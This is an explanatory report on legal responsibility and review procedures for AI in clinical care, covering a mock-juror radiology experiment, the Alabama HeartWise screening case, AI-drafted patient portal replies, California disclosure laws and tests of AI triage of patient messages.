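When a clinician overrides bad advice from software and prevents an error, nobody brings a claim. A hospital that learns about overrides only from complaints and lawsuits will therefore see mostly the mistaken ones, and may overestimate how often its clinicians should defer to the software.

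The bind is weaker in law than it looks in the table. Since the standard applies to conduct, a clinician is not negligent for rejecting a recommendation for a good reason, even if the software turns out to be right, or for following bad advice that a reasonable clinician would have trusted. But this only helps clinicians who can assess the advice, because a clinician who has no idea whether the software is right has no good reason to follow it or to reject it.

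Fear of lawsuits is already common among radiologists, who work with AI more than most physicians do. *Radiologist burnout*, a paper on AI and stress in the profession, cites a Society of Breast Imaging survey in which more than 52% of respondents named this fear as a source of stress. It also cites a European survey on who would be legally responsible for a harmful AI result. Forty-one percent of respondents expected it to be the radiologist, and another 41% favoured sharing responsibility with the manufacturer. Radiologists may reasonably worry about both possibilities, since the expert opinion they would rely on in court is divided.

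### How mock jurors judged a missed brain bleed

Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues tested how people judge a clinician who misses something that AI has found. They published the experiment in *Nature Health* on 10 March 2026, and Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes it. They gave 282 mock jurors a hypothetical malpractice case in which a radiologist failed to report a brain bleed that an AI system had flagged. The radiologist read the scan once in one version of the case, and both before and after seeing the AI's result in the other.

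Nearly 75% of jurors found a breach of duty when the radiologist read the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it twice. If half the jurors saw each version, the gap of about 22 percentage points has a margin of error of roughly 11 points either way. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, though the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

Jurors judged the radiologist who read the scan twice less harshly, even though that radiologist had two chances to find the bleed and missed it both times. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that jurors may reward a deliberate process, while a single read can look like passive deference to the AI. But the radiologist in this case did not defer to the AI, which had found the bleed. A simpler explanation is that reading the scan twice gave jurors evidence that the radiologist had formed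 an independent opinion and then reconsidered it.

Double reading could also help patients, because a radiologist who forms an opinion before seeing the AI's answer may be less likely to give that answer too much weight. The researchers think this would reduce automation bias and probably improve accuracy, but they did not measure accuracy in the experiment. Double reading may also take longer, so a hospital that adopted it only to look better in court might use more of its radiologists' time without evidence from this experiment that patients benefit.

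The experiment used vignettes, which are short written cases, whereas a real jury hears witnesses and opposing experts, receives instructions from a judge, and deliberates until it reaches a verdict. Many claims settle before a jury hears them, and in England a judge normally decides. A finding of breach also does not establish that the breach caused the harm. AJMC (2026), a managed care news outlet, notes that the study cannot predict real outcomes and may not generalise, and that nobody knows whether double reading would reduce blame if the AI had missed the bleed too.

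That last gap matters because wrong AI results can mislead radiologists, as they did in the mammogram experiment. Bernstein told AJMC that in other experiments, people who knew the AI's error rate were more sympathetic. If real jurors respond the same way, a radiologist would have a better defence for disagreeing with a system that often raises false alarms than with one that is rarely wrong. That seems fair, since a reasonable radiologist should take warnings from a more reliable system more seriously.

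### The Alabama heart-screening case

Courts have decided few cases about software that helps clinicians. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2020 paper on the UK and Ireland, observed that courts had so far seemed reluctant to make developers liable. The Alabama Supreme Court's May 2023 decision in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* (SC-2022-0847, available on the legal website Justia) gives a detailed example of such reluctance. The software in the case compared test results with preset protocols and may not count as AI, but the same dispute could easily arise over an AI system.

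Joshua Sampson was 29 when his family went to a clinic in August 2015 to find out whether they had inherited the congenital heart defect that killed his father. The clinic, owned by two family physicians, Dr Nixon and Dr Saylor, used a screening programme of up to 31 tests licensed from its developer, HeartWise. Clinic staff performed the tests, including an ultrasound of the heart's main pumping chamber, and sent the measurements to HeartWise. HeartWise staff entered them into software, which marked each result "normal" or "abnormal".

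The report marked the ultrasound result normal. Dr Saylor reviewed the report, and a nurse practitioner went through it with Sampson. According to his mother, the nurse practitioner told him in substance that he had a clean bill of health. Sampson collapsed and died less than three weeks later from an inherited heart condition. His widow sued HeartWise, the clinic and the physicians. The trial court ruled for all of them without a trial, but the Supreme Court's ruling was more complicated.

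| Claim | Supreme Court's decision |
|---|---|
| Negligence by HeartWise | Upheld the ruling for HeartWise |
| Fraud by HeartWise | Revived the claim |
| Negligence by the clinic and physicians | Revived the claims on procedural grounds |
| Fraud by the clinic | Upheld the ruling for the clinic |

The negligence claim against HeartWise failed for several reasons. Under the licence, the clinic kept "final decision-making authority with respect to patient care", while HeartWise had to supply the software, enter the data correctly and return the report. The court accepted that a mistake in the report could foreseeably injure a patient. But the only mistakes within HeartWise's responsibilities would have been entering data wrongly or using inaccurate protocols, and the widow had not alleged or shown either. She had accused HeartWise of misreading tests and failing to diagnose her husband, but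 reading tests and making diagnoses were the physicians' responsibilities. She argued on appeal that the programme was badly designed, but she had not alleged this in her complaint and her experts had not testified to it. The court added that her allegations concerned medical care, for which Alabama has a separate malpractice law, and she conceded that this law did not cover HeartWise.

Bettelheim (2026) writes in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that the developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. The licence was important, but this summary is too simple. Under the judgment, a patient with evidence could still sue a developer over wrong data or inaccurate protocols. The judgment also allowed the fraud claim against HeartWise to go ahead.

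That claim was about advertising. A HeartWise brochure promised that its assessment "[e]liminates months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis", but in court the company compared its programme to an X-ray that doctors must interpret. The Supreme Court found enough evidence for a jury to conclude that HeartWise's website had helped persuade Sampson to go to the clinic. One justice disagreed, partly because Sampson had written on a clinic form that he heard about the clinic from his sister. The court did not decide whether the advertising was false, but its ruling suggests that a developer cannot rely on its licence alone if it promises patients more than the licence says the software can do.

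The court said that interpreting scans and deciding whether to refer Sampson to a specialist "clearly belonged" to the physicians, but it did not decide whether they had performed those duties negligently. It revived the claims against them because they had never asked the trial court to dismiss those claims.

Some of the strongest criticism concerned the clinic's earlier decision to put Sampson through the programme at all. The widow's cardiology expert testified that the programme suited people in their fifties and that the clinic should never have used it for a 29-year-old. On this view, the clinic could have read the report carefully and still failed Sampson, because it was using the wrong test. A clinician who is responsible for a recommendation therefore also needs to check whether the software suits the patient.

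### What to record when following or overriding a recommendation

A clinician who has to justify a decision years later will depend on what they wrote at the time. Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, offer advice for a related situation, in which a surgeon and a patient use an AI risk estimate to choose a treatment. They recommend recording the estimate, its limits, the alternatives discussed and the reason for the decision. They also want a record of the model's version, because its performance can change when the developer updates it. For recommendations in general, a useful entry would contain:

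- the recommendation and the version of the software that produced it;
- the patient information the software used, with dates, and anything it reported as missing;
- what the clinician decided, including any alternative they considered;
- the reason, especially any fact about the patient that the software lacked.

In the warfarin case, a GP who overrode the recommendation could have written, "Tool advised higher dose. Not followed: diarrhoea and vomiting last week, not entered in tool. Dose unchanged, repeat blood test in three days." A GP who followed the same advice for another patient might write, "Tool advised higher dose. Followed: last three results too low, no recent illness, no missed tablets or new medicines." Both entries show that the GP considered the patient separately from the recommendation, which "Reviewed and agreed" would not show.

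Clinics should ask clinicians for a reason whether they follow the software or override it. If only overrides require a reason, following the software becomes quicker, and clinicians may correct fewer of its errors, as the data labellers did. The software can fill in its version and inputs automatically, so the clinician only has to write a sentence. Even that may be too much for trivial recommendations, so a clinic could require reasons only for those that start, stop or change a treatment or rule out a serious condition.

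A record of the clinician's reasons is particularly useful to a clinician who disagreed with the AI. According to *Radiologist burnout*, some institutions keep AI findings permanently on the stored images. Unless the radiologist's reason is stored there too, anyone who opens the scan after the patient has been harmed will see a warning and no explanation for rejecting it. A reason recorded before the outcome was known helps counter hindsight. It cannot make a bad decision reasonable, and a poor reason may rightly help the patient's case.

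### When the clinician cannot see that the inputs are incomplete

Some cases remain difficult even with a good record. The AMA wants legal protection for physicians who make errors because of AI. It worries that AI may give a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. Bettelheim reports that the physician may be unable to verify the inputs.

Suppose a physician is treating a woman for an infection. The software recommends an antibiotic at the full dose and displays "kidney function: normal". That result is eight months old, but the screen doesn't show its date. Last week a hospital found that her kidneys were failing, but its report reached the clinic as a scanned document, which the software cannot read. The patient doesn't mention her hospital visit, even when the physician asks about recent illness. The physician prescribes the full dose,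 and the drug builds up in the patient's body and seriously harms her.

The FDA's advice to warn clinicians about missing or corrupted data might not have helped, because the field contained a genuine but old result. The developer would have had to anticipate the problem and either display the result's date or make the software reject old results. Careful documentation would not have prevented the harm either, because the physician could have written "full dose, kidney function normal" in good faith.

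The physician could have found the scanned report in a few minutes but had no particular reason to look for it. If the patient had mentioned the hospital, a reasonable physician would have looked. A law that required a full search behind every recommendation would take up much of the time that the software saves, but if the law never required one, nobody might check the inputs.

The Alabama case shows why it matters who could have seen the gap, since missing information that is invisible on the screen may be obvious to someone elsewhere in the organisation. Dr Saylor testified that nobody interpreted the ultrasound film before Sampson died, and that he believed the clinic had sent HeartWise only measurements from the ultrasound. A person reading "normal" on the report could not have learned this from the word. The clinic was in a much better position to know, because its staff had made the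 film and its physicians were supposed to interpret scans.

The physician can likewise fairly be held responsible for checking the antibiotic recommendation if the software shows the date and source of every result that could change it. Otherwise, the physician must still give the patient an honest explanation and change the treatment promptly, but most of the blame belongs to whoever decided what the software would read and display.

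## Patient messages and the people who review them

Patients can follow advice in a portal message as soon as they read it. A woman told to halve her tablets can do so without a new prescription, whereas a recommended antibiotic has no effect until someone prescribes it. Any check therefore has to happen before someone sends the reply, and the sender is often not a physician.

### From the patient's message to the filed reply

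Clinics turned to AI drafting because patients were sending far more messages. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports a 157% rise from before the COVID-19 pandemic. It covers 23 US studies, seven of them in working clinics. All seven tested OpenAI's LLM GPT-4 inside record software from the company Epic. A reply in such a system goes through roughly five steps.

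1. The patient sends a message through the portal, and the software places it in an inbox, sometimes after sorting it by topic or urgency.
2. The software passes the message to the LLM with standing instructions and selected parts of the patient's record.
3. The LLM writes a draft, which appears below the patient's message.
4. A member of staff chooses "Start with Draft" or "Start Blank Reply", edits the text and sends it.
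5. The patient sees the reply in the portal under somebody's name, and the software files it in the record.

The second step limits what the draft can get right. In a pilot by English and colleagues, one of the studies in the review, some drafts became useful when the instructions included the assessment and plan from the patient's last visit. A reviewer may not know which parts of the record the LLM received. If the draft doesn't mention the patient's kidney disease, she cannot tell whether the disease is irrelevant or the LLM had no information about it.

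The fifth step determines what anyone can find out later. If the record holds only the final reply, an investigator who finds an error in it cannot tell whether the AI made the error and the reviewer missed it, or the reviewer added it. Yang and Xu recommend an audit trail that keeps both the AI's text and the clinician's changes. It should also name the reviewer, who may not be the person whose name is on the reply.

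### Who reviews drafts and whose name the patient sees

Like the invented clinic, English and colleagues' pilot included medical assistants. There were 14 of them, along with 93 physicians and advanced practice providers (such as nurse practitioners) and 12 nurses. Another pilot in the review included clinical pharmacists.

*The Effects of an Online Patient Portal* describes a cancer clinic where physicians had no duty to check or answer portal messages. The department created a role called "in-basket management" for a nurse, who read each message, decided how urgent it was and replied. One nurse said that "some nurses are being asked to potentially work outside of their scope of practice". Nurses had to deal with every message, including the many that raised questions they could not settle themselves.

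This problem can occur without AI, but an AI draft could make it worse. A nurse who doesn't know the answer to a patient's question has to ask someone before she can write a reply. With an AI draft, she already has a fluent answer that she could not have written herself, and sending it takes less effort than finding a physician.

The patient may not know about this. *AI in Healthcare*, a briefing from the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, points out that clinicians remain legally responsible for all communications under their name. A reply in the physician's name therefore identifies who must answer for it, but it can mislead the patient about who checked it. At the invented clinic, a patient who reads advice signed by her physician will reasonably assume that the physician has read it. The clinic could avoid this by signing the reply "Reviewed by Dana Ortiz, medical assistant, for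 Dr Patel". Some patients would then sensibly ask to speak to a nurse before changing a dose.

### Wording and clinical content

Reviewing a draft involves two checks, which require different knowledge.

| Check | Questions | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Is the reply polite and clear? Is it going to the right person? | The patient's message, the draft, and knowledge of who uses the portal account |
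| Clinical content | Is the reply true, and is it safe for this patient? Does it leave out anything the patient needs to do? | The relevant parts of the record, clinical knowledge, and authority to give the advice |

Checking the wording of AI replies takes effort. Lee and colleagues (2025) analyzed AI replies to primary care messages and found that they often met standards of good communication but also often fell short. Baxter and colleagues, whose study is also in Hu and colleagues' review, examined AI replies to 50 messages from unhappy patients and concluded that some could make an emotional exchange worse.

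Sending a reply to the wrong reader can also do harm. Parents often write from a teenager's portal account, and the teenager may have told the clinic things that a parent doesn't know. Tse and colleagues tested GPT-4 on messages from such accounts. When a parent or other representative was writing, the LLM recognised this 76% of the time. It disclosed confidential information unprompted in fewer than 1% of cases, but even one such reply could reveal a daughter's contraception to her mother. A receptionist who knows the family may be better at preventing this than a specialist who has never met them.

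Errors in clinical content are harder to spot, partly because they can appear in well-written text. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of medical AI, describes an evaluation in which AI rewrote hospital discharge documents for patients. The rewrites were easier to read, but clinicians found factual errors, omissions and mistakes that could affect safety. Patient satisfaction is a poor way for a clinic to judge its AI replies because it mostly reflects their wording. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review, warns that patients may not recognise flawed advice.

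### Who may own each check

A medical assistant can be responsible for the wording of a reply. She can see the patient's message and the draft, she can tell whether a sentence is rude or confusing, and the clinic can easily authorise her to fix it. If the clinic also gives her enough time, she meets all four conditions of meaningful review, so it is fair to hold her responsible for a reply that goes to the wrong parent.

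She cannot own the clinical content. As with recommendations, its owner should be someone who could properly have given the same advice without the AI. For a dose change that is a prescriber, but for a wound care question it may be a nurse.

A message should therefore pass from the wording reviewer to a clinician if the patient's message or the draft:

- mentions a symptom, even in passing;
- interprets a test result or diagnosis, or advises on a medicine;
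- tells the patient to do something about their health, or to wait;
- reassures the patient that something is normal or harmless;
- leaves the reviewer unsure whether any of these applies.

Reassurance belongs on the list because it is easy to mistake for politeness. "This is nothing to worry about" is a clinical judgement, and a patient who believes it may stay at home with a serious illness.

Editing a message for tone can undo the clinical check. Suppose a nurse approves the sentence "You must call us today", and an assistant then changes it to "Please feel free to call us" because it sounds friendlier. The patient may now think the call is optional. The clinical check should therefore come last, or any later change to an instruction or warning should go back to the clinician. Clinicians can also refer messages to administrative staff, since a physician has no special knowledge of why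 a patient received two bills.

Under these rules, office staff could still handle some messages, such as requests for directions, forms and appointment times. Clinicians could also approve standard answers in advance, for example on how long to fast before a blood test, and specify when staff may send them. A manager might object that most messages would still go to clinicians, whose workload was the reason for buying the software. If that is more than they can handle, the clinic has too few clinicians for its clinical questions, and asking a medical assistant to approve the answers hides this shortage without reducing it.

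### A kind, clear reply that is wrong

Suppose a father writes that his seven-year-old son has been vomiting since last night, is very thirsty and keeps going to the toilet. The AI draft says that the clinic is sorry his son feels ill and that stomach bugs usually pass within a day or two. It suggests small sips of water and invites the father to write again if he is worried.

This draft encourages the father to wait, but his son needs urgent medical care. Vomiting with great thirst and frequent urination can be a sign of diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood that is sometimes the first sign of diabetes in a child. A reviewer who checks only the wording would find nothing wrong with it and approve the draft.

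Under the split between wording and content, the assistant only has to notice that the father describes symptoms and pass the message to a nurse or physician. She does not have to recognise DKA. She is responsible if she ignores that rule, but if the clinic told her to answer such messages herself, the clinic is responsible for assigning the work to someone who could not do it.

### A billing reply to a message that mentions a symptom

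Another patient writes, "Why did I get two bills for my visit on the 3rd? I've been dizzy since then and nearly fell yesterday, so I may need to come back. Will that cost extra?" The software sends her message to the billing office. The draft reply correctly explains that one bill is for the visit and the other for a blood test, and adds that the clinic charges separately for follow-up visits.

Every sentence in the draft is true, and a billing clerk is the best person to check it. The draft is still unsafe because it does not address the patient's dizziness, and its last sentence might persuade the patient not to come back. The clerk can find this error by comparing the draft with the patient's message, but not by checking it against the billing records.

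The clerk is responsible for noticing the symptom and forwarding the message, which requires no medical training. She shouldn't send the billing answer first if doing so marks the message as finished, because the dizziness would then disappear from everyone's work list. The clinic is responsible for making forwarding easy and having a nurse available to receive the message. A clerk who has to call three departments to find a nurse will forward fewer symptoms.

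### The experiment with planted errors

Physicians who review AI-drafted messages may miss errors in them. Biro and colleagues tested this in a 2025 simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine*. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore-Washington area reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 portal messages, and four of the drafts contained errors.

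Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors. One draft misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's DKA as a stomach bug, as did the draft to the father in the invented example.

Each error was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians, and the average physician missed two-thirds of the flawed drafts. Only five flagged the omission in the DKA draft. One physician corrected all four flawed drafts, while the other 19 each sent at least one reply with an error. Even so, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

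Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent each flawed draft without any edits. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four must have edited each flawed draft but left the error in. They may have focused on the greeting or the length. A clinic that treats an edit as evidence of a careful check would have been wrong about those physicians.

The experiment was small and did not involve real patients. All the physicians worked from drafts, so we don't know how many would have mistaken DKA for a stomach bug when writing on their own. The researchers suggest that the physicians may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were correct, a familiar cause of automation bias. If so, physicians in a real clinic with fewer flawed drafts might catch an even smaller share of them.

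One possible remedy is to show the clinician the patient's message and ask how urgent it is before revealing the draft. The father's message might look more alarming to a physician who has not just read a paragraph about stomach bugs. This would resemble the radiologist's double reading of a scan. Because it would take longer, a clinic could reserve it for messages that describe symptoms.

### How GPT-4 drafts changed oncologists' advice

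An older study helps explain how physicians can edit a draft and still miss its main fault. *The effect of using a large language model to respond* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, *The Lancet Digital Health*, 2024) reports a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 wrote 100 questions from simulated cancer patients and an oncologist checked them for realism. Six radiation oncologists first answered such questions themselves, then edited GPT-4's answers until they were fit to send.

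The oncologists rated the unedited drafts in 156 survey responses, with two physicians rating some of the cases. They saw a risk of severe harm in 11 responses (7.1%) and a risk of death in one (0.6%). Most of the harmful drafts misjudged or failed to convey how urgent the problem was. GPT-4 is an old model, so these percentages are a poor guide to how often current systems make dangerous errors.

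The finding about the oncologists' own advice may be less dated, since it depends on people as well as on the model. Their unaided replies averaged 34 words, GPT-4's drafts 169, and the edited drafts 160. The edited drafts also covered a range of topics much closer to that of GPT-4's drafts than to that of the unaided replies. GPT-4's drafts were less likely than the unaided replies to tell a patient to come in for an examination and more likely to explain the illness or suggest self-care.

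The oncologists also agreed with each other more when they worked from drafts. Their average Cohen's kappa rose from 0.10 to 0.52, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Chen and colleagues suspect that the oncologists had partly adopted the LLM's assessment instead of using the draft to express their own, though greater consistency could be good for patients. A 34-word reply telling a patient to come in today may also be safer than 160 words of good general advice.

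Physicians sometimes depart further from the draft. In examples of real replies from a field study by Tai-Seale and colleagues, which Hu and colleagues also reviewed, physicians kept the AI's pleasantries but made substantive changes to the rest. Physicians answering their own patients have more to lose from a wrong reply and often know things that the draft omits, so the oncologists, who were writing to fictional patients, may have relied on the drafts more than they would at work.

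### What happened in working clinics

Clinicians in real practices don't use most AI-drafted replies to patients. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 healthcare professionals at a large New York health system used 19.4% of AI drafts between October 2023 and August 2024. Better instructions to the LLM raised use from 12% to 20%. The LLM drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that received no reply, so some of the time spent reading drafts was wasted.

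Researchers have found little evidence that drafts save time. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports on research at New York University in which clinicians saved about 20 seconds per reply when they used a draft, though reviewing and editing drafts might cancel this out. In the pilots that Hu and colleagues reviewed, reply times did not change significantly, and in one, clinicians spent longer reading. Clinicians in another pilot reported less exhaustion from work, perhaps because starting from a draft feels easier even when it is no faster.

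A larger study from 2026 suggests why so many drafts go unused. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* describes how Dartmouth researchers compared AI replies with physicians' actual replies, using 146,000 portal messages from more than 10,000 patients. The AI replies were often too long, failed to ask follow-up questions, and included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details. Similarity to a physician's reply is an imperfect measure of quality, because the physician may have written in a hurry, but the missing follow-up questions are still a serious fault. A physician who asked the father how much his son was drinking might have recognised DKA from his answer.

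Some clinicians were probably filtering out bad drafts, but the low use does not show that they caught the wrong ones. A clinician may reject a draft for being long-winded and accept a concise one that is wrong. These field studies mostly measured use, time and opinions, so they offer little evidence about how many wrong replies reached patients.

### Messages that nobody reads before they go out

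Clinics can also let software message patients without anyone checking each message. Hu and colleagues' review contains no field evidence on the safety of sending LLM-written replies this way, because staff in all seven live studies decided whether to use each draft.

A clinic can do much of the checking in advance when messages are fixed. *Real-world deployment and longitudinal evaluation of a human-in-the-loop telemedicine communication support system* describes a system that monitors patients remotely and uses templates instead of free text. LLMs helped write the templates, which clinicians and telemedicine staff then reviewed and refined. Predefined rules trigger each message, such as a reminder about a missing measurement or a warning about an abnormal one.

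A clinician can take time to review a message template and knows exactly what it will say. Someone must also be responsible for the rule that triggers the message, because an accurate, well-written warning about high blood pressure is useless if the threshold is so high that the warning arrives too late. An LLM's replies can't be approved in advance this way because it writes each one afresh, so a clinic that lets an LLM reply directly to patients is responsible for sending messages that nobody has reviewed.

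### California's disclosure law

California treats AI-generated patient messages differently depending on whether a licensed person has reviewed them. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (2024) applies to health facilities, clinics and physicians' offices that use generative AI (AI that creates text, images, audio or other content) to communicate with patients about their clinical information. The law defines clinical information as information about a patient's health status.

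Such a communication must include a disclaimer that generative AI produced it and clear instructions for contacting a human. The disclaimer must appear prominently at the beginning of a letter or email, stay visible throughout an online chat or video, and be spoken at the start and end of an audio message.

Neither requirement applies if a "human licensed or certified health care provider" has read and reviewed the communication. The law also excludes administrative matters, such as scheduling and billing, from its definition of clinical information.

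| AI-written message | Disclaimer and contact instructions |
|---|---|
| Advice about a symptom, sent without review | Required |
| The same advice, after approval by an unlicensed medical assistant | Required |
| The same advice, after a nurse has read and reviewed it | Not required |
| An appointment reminder or an explanation of a bill | Not required |

If the invented clinic were in California, the reply about the tight chest would therefore need a disclaimer at the top and instructions for reaching a human, even if the clinic's medical assistant had approved it. A private certificate in medical assisting probably would not change this, because the exemption covers only people with a licence or certificate under a particular part of California law. The law doesn't forbid an unlicensed person from checking the wording, and it sets no penalty for the assistant, since its enforcement provisions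 cover licensed facilities, licensed clinics and physicians.

The exemption is easier to meet than the conditions for meaningful review. The law does not define "read and reviewed", and it does not require the reviewer to have seen the patient's record or to know the relevant field of medicine. A physician who glances at 80 replies and approves them all could arguably remove the disclaimer from every one. Patients would then get less warning about replies that had been checked little more thoroughly than the assistant could have checked them itself.

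The billing exclusion has a similar gap. A reply that explains two bills and ignores the patient's dizziness contains no information about her health, so it arguably needs no disclaimer or contact instructions. The requirement depends on what the clinic sends, not on what the patient wrote. A clinic that relies on the exclusion should therefore also check incoming messages for symptoms.

A newer California law, enacted on 30 September 2026, goes beyond disclosure. According to CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026), it prohibits clinics from using AI to independently perform any clinical function that requires a professional licence. It exempts communication that involves no professional judgement, such as an automatic notice that a patient's record has changed. A disclaimer may therefore no longer be enough when an AI system independently tells patients how to change their medication.

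In August 2026, the Medical Board of California (2026) described a version of the bill that would also have stopped clinics from using AI to guide unlicensed staff in work that requires a licence. This would have covered, for example, a medical assistant who sends a dose change because the software drafted one. The official summary of the enacted law does not mention this prohibition, so the legislature may have removed it.

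### How patients react to disclosure

Patients can rarely detect AI drafting on their own. In a study by Yan and colleagues, patient advisers could not tell whether a human or an AI had written 76% of the messages. Patients therefore depend on the clinic to tell them, but a clinic may worry that disclosing AI use will make patients trust its replies less.

The best evidence in Hu and colleagues' review suggests that disclosing AI use does little to reduce patients' satisfaction. Cavalier and colleagues surveyed 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee about replies to three invented messages of varying seriousness. Physicians wrote some of the replies and lightly edited AI drafts for the others. Respondents preferred the AI replies, whether or not they knew about the AI and however serious the topic was. They were slightly less satisfied when told about the AI, but they still valued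 disclosure and liked the shortest statement best.

The survey respondents had volunteered to advise a health system, so they may be more comfortable with it than other patients. They were also judging replies to hypothetical problems, and a patient waiting to hear about a lump might mind AI drafting more. The survey still weakens the argument that clinics must hide AI drafting to keep patients' trust, particularly since patients who find out later may feel deceived.

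The Hastings Center raises the possibility that sending an AI draft under a clinician's name deceives patients, who expect a message from their care team to express human judgement. Whether it does depends partly on the review. If a physician has checked the advice and agrees with it, the reply expresses the physician's judgement even though software produced the wording. Expressions of sympathy are more difficult. A sentence saying the physician was sorry to hear of a patient's bereavement is misleading if the physician approved the draft without noticing the death.

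A useful disclosure would identify the reviewer as well as the AI, for example "AI helped to draft this reply. Maria Chen, registered nurse, checked it." That is short enough to suit the patients in the survey, and it makes clear who approved the advice. It would not help the father see that the reply about his son was wrong. A phone number and a plain instruction to call at once if the boy is very thirsty or keeps vomiting would help him more. California lets clinics drop the contact instructions once a licensed provider has reviewed a reply, but physicians missed so many errors in Biro and colleagues' experiment that clinics should keep the instructions in every reply about a patient's health.

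## Operational classifications and the staff who act on them

A phone number in a reply can't help the patient until the reply arrives, and the label used to sort the patient's message can determine how long that takes. At the invented clinic, a rule that no clinician had approved routed the message about the tight chest to the medical assistant.

Schedulers and clerks act on such labels all day, and a clinic could not ask a physician to approve each one. It needs a way to tell which labels office staff can act on without that approval.

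### When a sorting label is a clinical decision

One way to tell whether a label is a clinical classification is to ask what would happen to the patient if it were wrong. If the error would change whether the patient receives care, when, or what kind, the label is clinical. A clinician must then be responsible for the rule that produces it, even if office staff act on each case.

Under this criterion, only a label's consequences determine whether it is clinical, regardless of its name or the department that uses it. California's AB 3030, by contrast, separates clinical from administrative messages by their content. The label that sent the dizzy patient's question to the billing office was a clinical classification because it kept her message away from a nurse, even though the label looks administrative.

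The criterion should cover only changes in care that follow from what staff or software do with a label, without a further decision by the patient. Almost any error in a clinic could affect care. A wrong billing code, for example, might produce such a large bill that the patient cancels her next visit. If clinicians were responsible for every rule that might affect health, they would be running the whole office. With this limit, the billing office can be responsible for most billing codes. A diagnosis code that spreads from a bill into the patient's record is different, because clinicians may later treat the patient based on it.

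Being responsible for a rule is also much less work than being responsible for every case. A nurse might spend a day deciding which messages count as routine and an hour a week checking the results, while office staff handle thousands of messages under the rule.

### Applying the criterion to five labels

| Label | A wrong value that changes care | Must a clinician own the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment-type code | A patient with a new breast lump gets a telephone call instead of an examination | Yes, if the code sets the date, length or form of the visit |
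| No-show score | A patient who would have come shares a slot with someone else and goes home unseen | Only for some uses |
| Message marked "routine" | A patient with a heart problem waits two days for an answer | Yes |
| Referral priority | A specialist sees a growing tumour after three months instead of two weeks | Yes |
| Insurer's predicted length of stay | Coverage ends while the patient still needs daily nursing | Yes, if the prediction affects coverage |

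A single appointment-type code may set the fee, reserve a room and limit the visit to ten minutes by telephone. The office can be responsible for the fee, but a clinician has to decide which complaints are suitable for a telephone call.

The no-show score, which estimates how likely a patient is to miss an appointment, is the hardest of the five to place. If the clinic uses it to send extra reminders, a wrong score results in one unnecessary text message. If the clinic uses it to book two patients into one slot, a patient with a wrongly high score may get half a visit or none. A scheduling manager could switch the same score from reminders to double-booking in an afternoon without thinking of it as a medical decision. A clinic should therefore apply the criterion again whenever it finds a new use for an existing label.

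Referral priority is easier, since its purpose is to determine when a specialist sees the patient. Paris, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models accurately triage oculoplastic referrals?*, point out that problems of the eyelids, tear ducts and eye sockets range from the benign to those that threaten sight or life. They compared the urgency that five LLMs assigned to 100 invented referrals with the judgement of experts in the field, a standard that booking clerks could not have provided.

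### How well AI sorts patient messages

Clinics have good reason to want software that sorts messages, because most are not urgent. In *Unseen Insights*, a study of messages to eye clinics, the most common messages were administrative and non-acute questions, such as requests for refills and complaints of dry eyes. *Secure Patient Messaging in Ophthalmology* suggests that AI could send reports of sudden changes in vision straight to clinicians and leave routine questions to automated systems, but says that accuracy and safety still need testing in live settings.

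In *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of sorting on 2,000 real messages from 1,679 patients in Virginia, Washington and Ohio. All had Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. The researchers left out messages that were only about appointments, bills or refills. Three physicians judged each message without seeing the AI's answers or, at first, each other's. They identified a hazard, such as a cardiac symptom or an overdose, in 165 messages (8.2%). Their initial judgments agreed closely (a kappa of 0.82), so physicians could usually tell from the text alone whether a message contained a hazard.

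The AI tools did much worse. These are six of the 13 versions that Basu and colleagues tried:

| Tool | Hazards caught, of 165 | Harmless messages flagged, of 1,835 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 53 | 252 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 237 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 10 |
| Simple model based on word frequencies | 160 | 1,665 |
| The care network's own system, "reward-optimized" | 154 | 1,674 |
| The same system, "sensitivity-optimized" | 4 | 6 |

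The researchers told the three LLMs to put safety first and lean towards escalating, but the best one still missed two-thirds of the hazards. Showing them examples of similar messages with the physicians' labels did not help much. Newer LLMs may do better, but a clinic would have to test that on its own patients' messages.

Before the test, the researchers set a standard for sorting without a physician: a tool had to catch at least 80% of hazards and correctly pass at least 80% of harmless messages. No tool or combination met it. Two arrangements caught enough hazards to be useful if clinicians reviewed everything flagged, but both flagged most of the messages. The more sensitive one caught 93.9% of hazards and flagged 878 of every 1,000 messages. It would spare clinicians from urgently reviewing the other 122, but five of those would be hazards. That is a poor result, because the rate of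 about 4% is still half the rate among all the messages.

These patients averaged about four emergency department visits a year, so hazards were probably more common than in an ordinary clinic. Each tool also processed one message at a time and could not ask a follow-up question. The evaluation used old messages, so it could not show how many of the missed hazards staff would have noticed. Basu and colleagues write that medical assistants or care coordinators usually read messages first. If a clinic lets software file messages as harmless, those staff may no longer read them.

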